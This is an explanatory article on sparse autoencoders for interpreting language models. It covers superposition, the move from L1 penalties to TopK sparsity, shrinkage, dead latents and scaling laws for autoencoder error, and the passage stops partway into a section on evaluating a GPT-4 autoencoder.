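# k-Sparse Autoencoders and Sparse Feature Circuits for Interpreting Language Models

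## Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders and sparse feature circuits are methods of mechanistic interpretability, the part of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining the computations inside it. Researchers apply them mostly to language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT. A sparse autoencoder converts the long list of numbers that a language model computes for a word into a short list of active units. Researchers hope that each unit stands for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or legal vocabulary. A sparse feature circuit is a graph that shows how these units affect one another as the model produces a particular output. Engineers choose how a language model learns, but they do not write the rules it ends up following. Both methods try to recover some of those rules after training.

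### The parts of a transformer

Almost all well-known language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. It begins by looking up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token. From there on, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, the model keeps a running sum for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads from that sum, computes something and adds the result back in. If one leaves out a rescaling step (layer normalisation), a single layer performs two additions:

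h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream on entry, Attn is the attention layer and MLP is the multi-layer perceptron. The attention layer moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to each token it can attend to, then copies some of their information into the stream of the current token. When a model continues "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", attention heads can carry the name "Bob" to the end of the text, where the model uses it to predict the next word.

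The MLP layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The nonlinear function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of the longer vector are the neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

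Here, an activation is the vector that the model computes for one token in the residual stream after some layer, at the output of an attention layer, or in the neurons of an MLP. A residual-stream activation has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, a small open model used in much of this research, and can have tens of thousands in large models.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons seem like natural units for an explanation because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, which makes meaningful properties somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons. The residual stream has no such preferred coordinates. Rotating it, and rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is little reason to expect any single coordinate of the stream to mean anything.

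Even in MLP layers, many neurons are hard to describe simply. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found one that responds to a mix of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Saying that the model did something because this neuron was active explains little, since the neuron could be responding to any of four unrelated kinds of text.

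The best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) sets out in detail. It holds that models store more features than they have dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input or the coming output that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". The hypothesis assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A d-dimensional space can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. According to the hypothesis, models use these almost perpendicular directions to store the extra features. This causes interference, because one active feature then looks like faint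 activity in others.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the idea with three colours in a plane:

red = (1, 0)

green = (−1/2, √3/2)

blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The three arrows point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. Each coordinate depends on more than one colour. The first rises with red and falls with green and blue, which makes it a simple polysemantic neuron. Because three numbers are stored as two, different combinations of red, green and blue must sometimes land on the same point. A dark red, with one third of red and no green or blue, lands on (1/3, 0). A salmon colour, with full red, two thirds of green and two thirds of blue, lands there too, because 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so nobody can tell from the point alone which of the two produced it. But if at most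 two of the three colours may be present at once, salmon is excluded, and each remaining point corresponds to exactly one combination. Sparsity, the condition that few features are active at a time, makes the stored information recoverable.

Elhage and colleagues also showed that training can produce such arrangements. They gave small networks five features of unequal importance to store in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposing pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. They said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

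Superposition in language models remains a disputed hypothesis, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Polysemantic neurons alone do not establish it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that features at right angles to one another also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give another example, with a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron is active only for the first feature, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it is active for the first two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features, even though the features are not in superposition.

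### The sparse autoencoder

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, one can try to learn the list from the activations alone. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, a study of the visual cortex, traces this problem to the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who proposed that sensory neurons represent the world accurately with as few of them active as possible. In 1996, Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* turned that idea into a learning algorithm that rebuilt each natural image from a few elements of a learned dictionary. The elements came to resemble the receptive fields of simple cells, which are neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular place and angle.

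In 2023 two groups applied the approach to language models using sparse autoencoders. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken and colleagues worked on the neurons of their one-layer model, using 8 billion activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries.

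A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one hidden layer, much wider than the activation it receives. The units of that hidden layer are its latents. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, an activation x passes through two steps:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix E and the biases b and c produce z, the list of latent values, most of which should be zero. The decoder matrix D then produces x̂, the reconstruction. Each column of D is a direction in activation space that belongs to one latent, so the whole operation amounts to writing the activation as a weighted sum:

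x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + ε

The last term, ε, is the error term, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the following loss small on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first part is the squared length of the error term. The second is the L1 norm of z, which here is the sum of the latent values, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher picks. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The goal is to keep the number of active latents, L0, low, but L0 does not change under small adjustments of the weights, so it provides no gradient for training. The L1 norm is a workable substitute, with two complications. The columns of D need a fixed length, since otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every latent value and lengthening the columns to compensate. The penalty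 also makes the values of active latents smaller than the best reconstruction would require. The k-sparse autoencoder avoids the penalty by keeping the k largest latents and setting the rest to zero.

An autoencoder for the colour example has three latents, whose decoder directions are red, green and blue. Its encoder computes the dot product of the input with each direction and applies ReLU, with no biases. For pure red, (1, 0), the dot products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so only the red latent is active and the reconstruction is perfect. For red plus green, (1/2, √3/2), the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The correct two latents are active, but interference has halved their values, so the reconstruction has the right direction but half the right length. The other half is the error term, with a squared length of 1/4. At λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 for pure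 red and 0.35 for red plus green.

A search through all pairs of colours would have found the exact answer for the second input. With thousands of directions, such a search takes a great deal of computation, which is one reason Bricken and colleagues chose an autoencoder. Their other reason was that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself cannot. An autoencoder's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should separate features about as well as one.

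Two numbers describe how a trained autoencoder performs, though neither measures whether its latents are meaningful. L0 is the number of latents active on a token, usually averaged over many tokens. Normalised squared error is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 means a perfect reconstruction and 1 means no improvement on that guess.

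### How a latent gets its label

After training, the latents have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent takes its highest values and look for what they have in common. Since there are thousands of latents or more, they mostly leave this to another language model. In the procedure Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model writes a description from some passages and then uses it to predict the latent's values on others. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Scores varied widely among the first five latents in one of their dictionaries. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored only 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" had a negative score, −0.11.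 On average, the latents scored well above neurons and other baselines in the early layers, but this advantage nearly disappeared by the final layer.

A latent's effect on the model's output is a second source of evidence about what the latent represents. Multiplying its decoder direction by the unembedding matrix estimates how much the latent raises or lowers each token's logit, and the tokens with the largest increases suggest what it promotes. This is a fairly independent check on the latent's label because the autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on the model's predictions.

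The third test is ablation, which means replacing a component's value with zero, or with its average over some dataset, and running the rest of the model to see what changes. Setting a single latent to zero means subtracting zᵢdᵢ from the activation, which leaves the error term unchanged. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, warn against replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, because that also removes the error term and the measured effect mixes the two changes.

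Bricken and colleagues applied all of these tests to one latent. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their training data but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98% of those on which its value was above 5. The tokens it promoted most were pieces of Arabic characters, and ablating it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron matched it, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The label is still a simplification. When the latent was weakly active, only a quarter of the tokens were Arabic, and it was inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different latent was active. Bricken and colleagues also chose this example because it was easy to check.

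The evidence is weaker for most latents. A label drawn from high-scoring passages describes when a latent is active, which is only a correlation and doesn't show how the model uses the latent. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) found that about a quarter of latents in two Gemma 2 models promote a coherent group of tokens, though this share depends on thresholds they chose. For latents that qualified, ablation gave causal evidence for the label. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, ablating such a latent changed the logit of its top token more than ablating a comparable latent from the same layer did, in 88 to 100% of pairs. The remaining latents may have effects that no list of tokens would show, such as changing which positions the next attention layer attends to.

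### From units to circuits

A circuit is a part of a model's computation that accounts for one behaviour, drawn as a graph. Its nodes are components such as attention heads, neurons or latents, and its edges show how one component affects another.

Makhzani and Frey introduced the k-sparse autoencoder in 2013, and Gao and colleagues applied it to language models in 2024. The sparse feature circuit is a separate invention. Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced it in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), where they built graphs from the latents and error terms of ordinary ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty. A k-sparse autoencoder also splits each activation into latents and an error term, so it can supply the nodes of a circuit too.

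## Fixing the number of active units with TopK

The k-sparse autoencoder comes from image recognition. By 2013 researchers had noticed that classifiers often did better when their inputs came from a network with few active hidden units. The methods that produced such inputs combined special activation functions, random sampling and penalties, so it was hard to tell how much of the improvement came from sparsity itself. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, built an autoencoder to find out. Its hidden layer computes a linear function of the input, keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero. That selection is the only nonlinear step in the network. The encoder and decoder share the same weights.

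"k-Sparse Autoencoders" trained its networks without labels on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), photographs of toys (NORB) and small patches of natural images (CIFAR-10). For the digits and toys, it then trained a classifier on the latents. The classifier got 1.35% of the digits wrong with k = 25 and 8.6% of the toys wrong with k = 150, which was better than several other ways of learning features without labels. After the networks were fine-tuned on labelled images, however, autoencoders trained with dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, did better. With a large k, the latents responded to small local details such as bits of strokes, while with a very small k they came to resemble whole digits.

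### The forward pass

Eleven years later Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, applied the idea to language models. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019 whose activations have 768 numbers, and of GPT-4 and smaller models of the same design. Before an activation enters the autoencoder, they subtract the average of its entries and rescale it to length 1. The autoencoder then computes

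z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

and training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

W_enc, W_dec and b_pre are the E, D and b of the ReLU autoencoder, and the decoder works as before. The TopK autoencoder drops the L1 penalty and the encoder's second bias, c. Removing c made no difference to the final error, although training converged slightly more slowly. In practice, Gao and colleagues add a small extra term to the loss to revive dead latents, which no longer activate on any input.

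The encoder subtracts b_pre from the activation and takes the dot product of the result with each row of W_enc. Each dot product is one latent's pre-activation. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero.

Suppose an autoencoder has five latents and k = 2, and the pre-activations for some token are

(2.1, 0.3, 1.7, −0.4, 0.9)

The two largest belong to latents 1 and 3, so

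z = (2.1, 0, 1.7, 0, 0)

and the reconstruction is 2.1d₁ + 1.7d₃ + b_pre. A ReLU would have removed only the negative number and left four latents active.

TopK can keep a negative number. In the earlier example with three colours, pure red gives the pre-activations 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so with k = 2 TopK would keep red and one of the two negative values. Gao and colleagues' code therefore also applies a ReLU, which makes k an upper limit on the number of active units. The ReLU makes little difference for language models, because at reasonable settings the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive. The training curves with and without it are indistinguishable.

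### The backward pass

Training then works backwards from the loss to find how a small change in each weight would alter it. Write pᵢ for the pre-activation of latent i, and ε for the error term x − x̂. The derivatives are

∂loss/∂pᵢ = −2 ε·dᵢ if latent i is among the k largest

∂loss/∂pᵢ = 0 if it is not

The gradient for latent 5 is exactly zero because, if the latent rose from 0.9 to 1.0 in the example, it would still rank third, so z and the loss would not change.

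Suppose that ε has a dot product of 0.2 with d₁ and −0.1 with d₃. The five derivatives are then

(−0.4, 0, 0.2, 0, 0)

Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so the next step raises the value of latent 1 and lowers that of latent 3. This is the right correction because the reconstruction contains too little of d₁ (the error still points partly along it) and too much of d₃. Latents 2, 4 and 5 receive no gradient from this token, even though two of them had positive pre-activations.

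By the chain rule, the gradient for an active latent is −2(ε·dᵢ)(x − b_pre) for its row of W_enc and −2zᵢε for its column of W_dec. Both are zero for an inactive latent. Only b_pre, which all the latents share, receives a gradient from every token.

Stevens implements TopK in a few lines of PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, by multiplying the pre-activations by a list of zeros and ones. In the example the list is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0). The backward pass treats this list as a constant, so the gradient doesn't reflect the effect of changing it. If latent 5's pre-activation rose above 1.7, latent 5 would replace latent 3 and the reconstruction would change abruptly. Such swaps happen during training, but only as a by-product of updates that reduce the error with the current selection.

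Because few latents are active, most of the computation can skip the inactive ones. Gao and colleagues estimate that this could reduce compute by up to a factor of six in theory, with only the encoder's forward pass still involving every latent. However, TopK is also one cause of dead latents, because a latent that never ranks among the top k on any token gets no gradient from the squared error and cannot recover.

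### What is wrong with the L1 penalty

The L1 penalty is meant to keep the number of active latents low, but it penalizes their total magnitude. The lists (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have an L1 norm of 4, although the first has one active latent and the second has four.

Researchers also can't tell from the penalty's weight, λ, how many latents will be active, so they have to train several autoencoders to get a particular L0. Gao and colleagues tried five values of λ and four learning rates for their ReLU baseline on GPT-2 small, and still had to interpolate between runs to compare methods at an L0 of exactly 128. With TopK, they got that L0 by setting k to 128.

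The third fault is shrinkage, the lowering of active values below their best level. A single latent is enough to show it. Take an activation that consists of one feature with strength a, lying along a decoder direction of length 1, and leave out the biases. If the latent has value z, the error has length |a − z|, and the loss is

(a − z)² + λz

Its derivative with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ. Setting this to zero gives

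z = a − λ/2

With a = 2 and λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest at z = 1.75, where it is 0.0625 + 0.875 = 0.9375. Perfect reconstruction, z = 2, has a loss of 1. Training therefore settles on a value that is too small, even though the autoencoder could represent the activation exactly and the smaller value makes the representation no sparser. TopK has no such penalty, so the loss for any latent it keeps is lowest at z = a.

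The formula subtracts the same amount from every feature, so weak features lose a larger share of their value. At λ = 0.5, a feature of strength 2 loses an eighth of its value, a feature of strength 0.5 loses half, and any feature of strength 0.25 or less becomes zero. Statisticians have known about this effect since the 1990s from the Lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), a regression method with the same penalty.

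Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived this result for sparse autoencoders and looked for the effect in Pythia-70M. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on each of the model's six layers. The reconstructions were on average 84 to 89% as long as the original activations in the first five layers, and almost full length in the last. Shrinkage may not explain the whole shortfall, because a reconstruction that leaves something out tends to be shorter than the original even when every latent has its best value.

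To test this more directly, Wright and Sharkey tried to repair the damage by giving each latent a scaling factor and training only these factors, without the penalty. This reduced the squared error by 6%. It also undid 16% of the increase in perplexity (a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text) caused by inserting the reconstructions into the language model. When they let the decoder directions adjust too, the figures were 9% and 24%. Weaker latents needed proportionally larger corrections, as the formula predicts. But latents that were active more often also needed larger corrections, and the formula does not include frequency. The one-latent derivation evidently does not fully describe an autoencoder in which many latents overlap.

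*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) attributes shrinkage to the encoder both detecting which features are present and estimating how strong they are. The sparsity penalty helps with detection by keeping the number of detected features small, but it makes the strength estimates worse.

ReLU itself makes the two jobs hard to separate. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present and low, but not always negative, when the feature is absent. ReLU lets the low positive values through as false positives. Lowering the encoder's bias removes them but also lowers the genuine values by the same amount. In the example with five latents, suppose that 0.3 and 0.9 are false positives. Lowering every latent's bias by 1 would remove both, but would also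 reduce 2.1 and 1.7 to 1.1 and 0.7. TopK removes the false positives and leaves 2.1 and 1.7 unchanged.

### Re-optimising the active values

Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage with a refinement experiment. They ran an activation through a trained autoencoder, then froze the decoder and the set of active latents. Next, they searched for the positive values of those latents that minimized the squared error. If an autoencoder systematically underestimates their values, the refined values should be larger than the originals.

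In ReLU autoencoders, the re-optimized activations were larger on average than the encoder's original ones. In TopK autoencoders, the activations changed less and rose about as often as they fell, so there was no sign of shrinkage.

Refinement nevertheless improved the reconstructions of both types. The colour example shows why TopK values can be wrong even without an L1 penalty. For red plus green, the encoder gave both correct latents a value of 1/2, and refinement would raise both to 1 and rebuild the input exactly. An encoder computes each value from a single dot product, so it cannot adjust for which other latents are active on the same token. Training can make the values right on average, but they will still be off on individual tokens.

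The experiment also shows that shrinkage is only part of the problem with L1. Even after refinement, ReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations less well than TopK autoencoders. Refinement gives the active latents their best possible values, so the remaining gap must come from the choice of latents or from the decoder directions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had similarly concluded from their work on Gated autoencoders that training with the L1 penalty can produce worse directions, which rescaling the values afterwards does not repair.

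### TopK against its rivals

Two other designs from 2024 also avoid shrinkage. The Gated autoencoder computes two numbers for each latent, g for detection and m for strength, from the same encoder direction but with different scales and biases. The latent's value is ReLU(m) if g is positive and zero otherwise. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of g, so it no longer directly shrinks the strength. The on-off step provides no gradient, so training needs a second reconstruction task, in which the decoder rebuilds the activation from the positive parts of g. This increases the compute for each training step by up to 50%. Glen Taggart's ProLU gives each latent a learned threshold, setting values below it to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. The threshold has no usable gradient either, and Taggart offered two ways to approximate one.

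Gao and colleagues trained all these types of autoencoder on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. With 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower squared error than ReLU and ProLU at the same L0, but only matched Gated. The gap between TopK and ReLU widened as the number of latents grew.

They then replaced GPT-2's residual stream at layer 8 with the reconstruction x̂, ran the remaining layers and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. With 131,072 latents, TopK worsened the predictions less than every rival, including Gated. The same was true among autoencoders with equal squared error and an L0 of 128. TopK's errors must therefore have fallen more in directions that matter little to GPT-2's predictions. Runs on GPT-4 gave the same result, though Gao and colleagues were less confident in them.

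Dead latents do not explain TopK's advantage, since the other methods produced no more of them than TopK did. The comparison with ProLU covers a narrower range than it appears to, because autoencoders trained with one of its two approximate gradients never averaged more than 25 active latents, however small the penalty. Gao and colleagues also tuned the competing methods themselves, so results from a second laboratory would be useful.

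In *Jumping Ahead*, Google DeepMind researchers trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents at three layers of Gemma 2 9B, on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. Their own design, JumpReLU, which uses learned thresholds, matched TopK's fidelity at a given L0 and was often slightly better. They measured fidelity mainly by the increase in the language model's loss, the measure on which TopK had outperformed every alternative tested at OpenAI. TopK therefore has a well-supported advantage over ReLU with an L1 penalty, but no clear one over the best alternatives.

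In the Gemma study, five people rated how interpretable 405 latents were without knowing which type of autoencoder each came from, and the ratings for TopK, Gated and JumpReLU were also similar. TopK had more latents than Gated that were active on over 10% of tokens. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they never made up more than 0.06% of the total.

TopK also did better than plain ReLU when Gao and colleagues described latents with simple token patterns, which an automatic procedure extracted from example texts. The patterns for TopK latents matched a share of the latent's activations more than 1.5 times as large as those for ReLU latents did, with slightly more false matches. They attribute this improvement to TopK removing weak, spurious activations. TopK also generally did better when they searched for single latents that could separate texts by known properties, such as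 language or topic.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* cites a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues in which the newer types of sparse autoencoder improved the trade-off between sparsity and the language model's loss, but none was definitively superior on downstream tasks.

### Why low error with few latents is not the goal

A lower error at the same L0 does not always make an autoencoder more useful. Gao and colleagues give the example of an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1, whose latent directions fill the whole activation space. Every activation then has its own latent, pointing in exactly the same direction, so the error is zero and L0 is 1, both ideal values. But this autoencoder is useless for understanding the language model, because it is just a list of all possible activations.

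The plane from the colour example shows how this happens. If n directions are spaced evenly around a circle and k = 1, no activation lies more than 180/n degrees from the nearest direction, so the squared reconstruction error is at most sin²(180°/n) of the activation's squared length. That bound is 75% with three directions, 6.7% with twelve, and less than 0.01% with 360. The dictionary of 360 directions has almost no error and uses one latent at a time, whereas the dictionary of red, green and blue needs two latents for a mixture. But the smaller dictionary is more informative, because it represents red plus green as a combination of two parts that also occur elsewhere. The larger one gives the mixture its own latent, which is no more related to the latent for red than to any other.

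Real autoencoders are far from this extreme, because the number of directions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and GPT-2 small has 768. Still, the example shows that squared error and L0 do not distinguish a dictionary of reusable parts from a catalogue of special cases. An autoencoder that improves a little on both measures may have found better features, or slightly more of its features may cover special cases.

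Training on squared error also does not lead to one particular dictionary. According to *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, the features sparse autoencoders learn can vary substantially with the random numbers training starts from. In TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small penalty on the squared size of the weights increased the share of features that appeared in all three runs compared. The penalty also roughly doubled the success rate of steering, which means changing a model's output by altering a latent. The average automated interpretability score stayed essentially the same.

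## Training large autoencoders and measuring their quality

GPT-4 probably represents a very large number of features, so an autoencoder needs many latents to have a chance of finding most of them. The largest autoencoder Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. At such sizes, most of the latents can die during training, and it becomes harder to tell whether the extra ones are useful.

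### Why latents die

A latent dies under TopK when its activation is never among the k largest on any token, because it then gets no gradient. This is more likely in large dictionaries because more latents compete for the same k active positions on each token. With k = 32 and 2 million latents, the average latent is active on about one token in 65,000.

Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead once it has been inactive for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests on GPT-2 small. They also cite an Anthropic autoencoder with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Dead latents waste computation and raise the reconstruction error because fewer latents are left to reconstruct the input.

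The first of their two remedies is to initialize the decoder with random directions and the encoder as its transpose, so that each latent initially reads the same direction that it writes. The encoder and decoder can diverge later in training. If the directions were unrelated at the start, a latent could respond strongly to an activation and then add something to the reconstruction that the activation doesn't contain, and training would suppress that latent.

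The other remedy is an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which gives dead latents the job of modelling the error term ε:

ε̂ = W_dec z_aux

total loss = ‖ε‖² + (1/32)‖ε − ε̂‖²

Here z_aux contains the values of the dead latents with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and zeros elsewhere. This adds only about 10% to the computation because the encoder has already computed every pre-activation.

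In the earlier example with five latents and k = 2, latent 5 had a pre-activation of 0.9 and a gradient of zero. Suppose it is dead and the auxiliary loss uses one dead latent at a time. Then ε̂ = 0.9d₅. If ε has a dot product of 0.5 with d₅, the derivative of the auxiliary term with respect to the pre-activation is −2(0.5 − 0.9)/32 = 0.025, which is small but no longer zero. The auxiliary term also turns d₅ towards the part of the error that ε̂ does not yet reconstruct. On a later token where that part is large, latent 5 may rank among the top two, and the main loss then starts training it again.

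With either remedy, the number of dead latents in autoencoders for GPT-2 small generally fell during training after an early spike. Only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead when both remedies were used.

Both remedies have become common. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen team, 2026) describes more than 500 TopK autoencoders, covering every layer of seven language models. It uses the auxiliary loss with the same weight of 1/32 and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of the autoencoders. However, each has at most about 128,000 latents, which makes dead latents much easier to avoid than with 16 million. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) initializes the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, even though its autoencoders use JumpReLU rather than TopK. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) instead resamples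 dead latents every 2,000 training steps. Most of its 80 small TopK autoencoders used nearly all their latents by the end of training.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, trained autoencoders with up to a million latents on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B. These outputs vary mostly within a subspace. Their effective dimension is about 60% of the full dimension, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. Autoencoders trained on activations with a lower effective dimension had more dead latents, perhaps because many random starting directions point where the activations vary little. Wang and colleagues therefore chose starting directions within the subspace where the activations mostly vary.

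They also changed the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam, the usual optimizer, moves each weight according to a running average of past gradients, so the weights of a latent that has just dropped out of the top k keep changing based on outdated gradients. They replaced it with SparseAdam, which updates only weights whose current gradient is not zero. The two changes together cut the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%. The new starting directions alone left more latents dead at the largest sizes than AuxK did, but gave a lower error, so the latents that AuxK revives seem to contribute little to the reconstruction. The new starting directions help only slightly on activations that fill most of their space, such as most residual streams.

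The 10-million-token threshold also does not distinguish latents that never activate from those that activate rarely. In experiments with artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that many supposedly dead latents still activated, but far less often than the threshold requires. These rarely active latents became more common when few latents could be active at once, even with an auxiliary loss.

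### How error falls with size

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes on GPT-4 activations until the error stopped improving, and fitted one formula to the results. With n latents, of which k are active, the normalised squared error is

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first exponential is the part of the error that more latents can remove. The second does not contain n, so it is a floor. For k = 32, ln k is 3.47 and the formula simplifies to

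L(n, 32) ≈ 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20

This gives 0.22 + 0.20 = 0.42 with n = 131,072 and 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 with n = 16.8 million. Multiplying the number of latents by 128 thus reduces the first term by a little over half and leaves the second unchanged.

The constant −0.042 multiplies the product of the two logarithms, so adding latents shrinks the first part by a larger proportion when k is larger. Doubling n shrinks it by 11% at k = 32 and by 14% at k = 128. A larger k lowers the error in any dictionary with more than about 500 latents, because the product term then outweighs the term with the positive constant 0.26, which alone would make the error rise with k. At n = 131,072, raising k from 32 to 128 lowers the total error from 0.42 to 0.34. Reaching 0.34 with k = 32 would take about 19 times as many latents. The floor also falls with k, but slowly, from 0.20 to 0.18 over the same range.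 These relationships hold only while k is much smaller than the number of dimensions, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number.

The floor surprised Gao and colleagues, because a large enough dictionary can in principle reduce the error to zero. They do not fully understand it, but they hypothesize that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, some of which may be pure noise. When they trained autoencoders on random Gaussian numbers in 768 dimensions, the error fell with dictionary size n as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) for GPT-2 small. At the slower rate, doubling the dictionary removes less than 3% of the error. The error from such a component would look constant over any testable range of sizes, so the floor may be a very slow decline.

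Later work on a different model found a similar limit. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) fitted a formula to results from 96 autoencoders for one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, with 32 active latents on average. The formula gives a ceiling of 0.76 on explained variance, which is roughly one minus the normalised error, so the error has a floor of about 0.24. This limit is also an extrapolation, since the best autoencoder they trained reached an explained variance of 0.72. Separate studies of the error term examine what the unexplained part contains.

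Larger autoencoders also need more training. For GPT-4, the number of tokens before the error stops improving grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so doubling the latents takes about 57% more tokens. Tokens can't keep growing more slowly than latents indefinitely, because each latent would be active on fewer tokens and would eventually get almost no training signal. With k fixed, larger language models in the GPT-4 family needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and for them the autoencoder's error fell more slowly as latents were added.

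An autoencoder can lower its error without finding more features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as dividing a fixed number of latents among features. If every feature is either on or off, each needs only one latent, and an extra latent is best used for the most common feature still missing. But some features may be manifolds, which take a continuous range of values, like positions on a circle. The autoencoder can then keep lowering its error by using more latents to cover a common manifold more finely, much like the dictionary of 360 directions in the plane.

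An autoencoder can use additional latents to represent new features or to represent a feature manifold more finely, and the balance depends on two rates. Suppose that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that the error on a manifold with m latents falls as m^(−β). If β is smaller than α, adding latents to the manifold eventually reduces the error more than using them for the remaining rare features, so most of the dictionary ends up representing the manifold. In one simulation with a single manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The total error still followed a smooth power law, so this problem would not be visible in the scaling curve.

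Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in language models, since nobody knows either rate. They also found a reason for optimism, because the error stopped falling after a few latents when the points on an artificial manifold varied in strength as well as direction. That would leave the other latents free for rarer features.

### Two readings of the GPT-4 autoencoder

Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train the 16-million-latent autoencoder until its error stopped improving, so the 0.30 above is a prediction for a fully trained autoencoder of that size. They repeated the GPT-2 prediction test with the autoencoder they did train, replacing GPT-4's residual stream five sixths of the way through the network.

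By the usual measure the result is excellent. That measure compares three losses, where a lower loss means better predictions:

fraction recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

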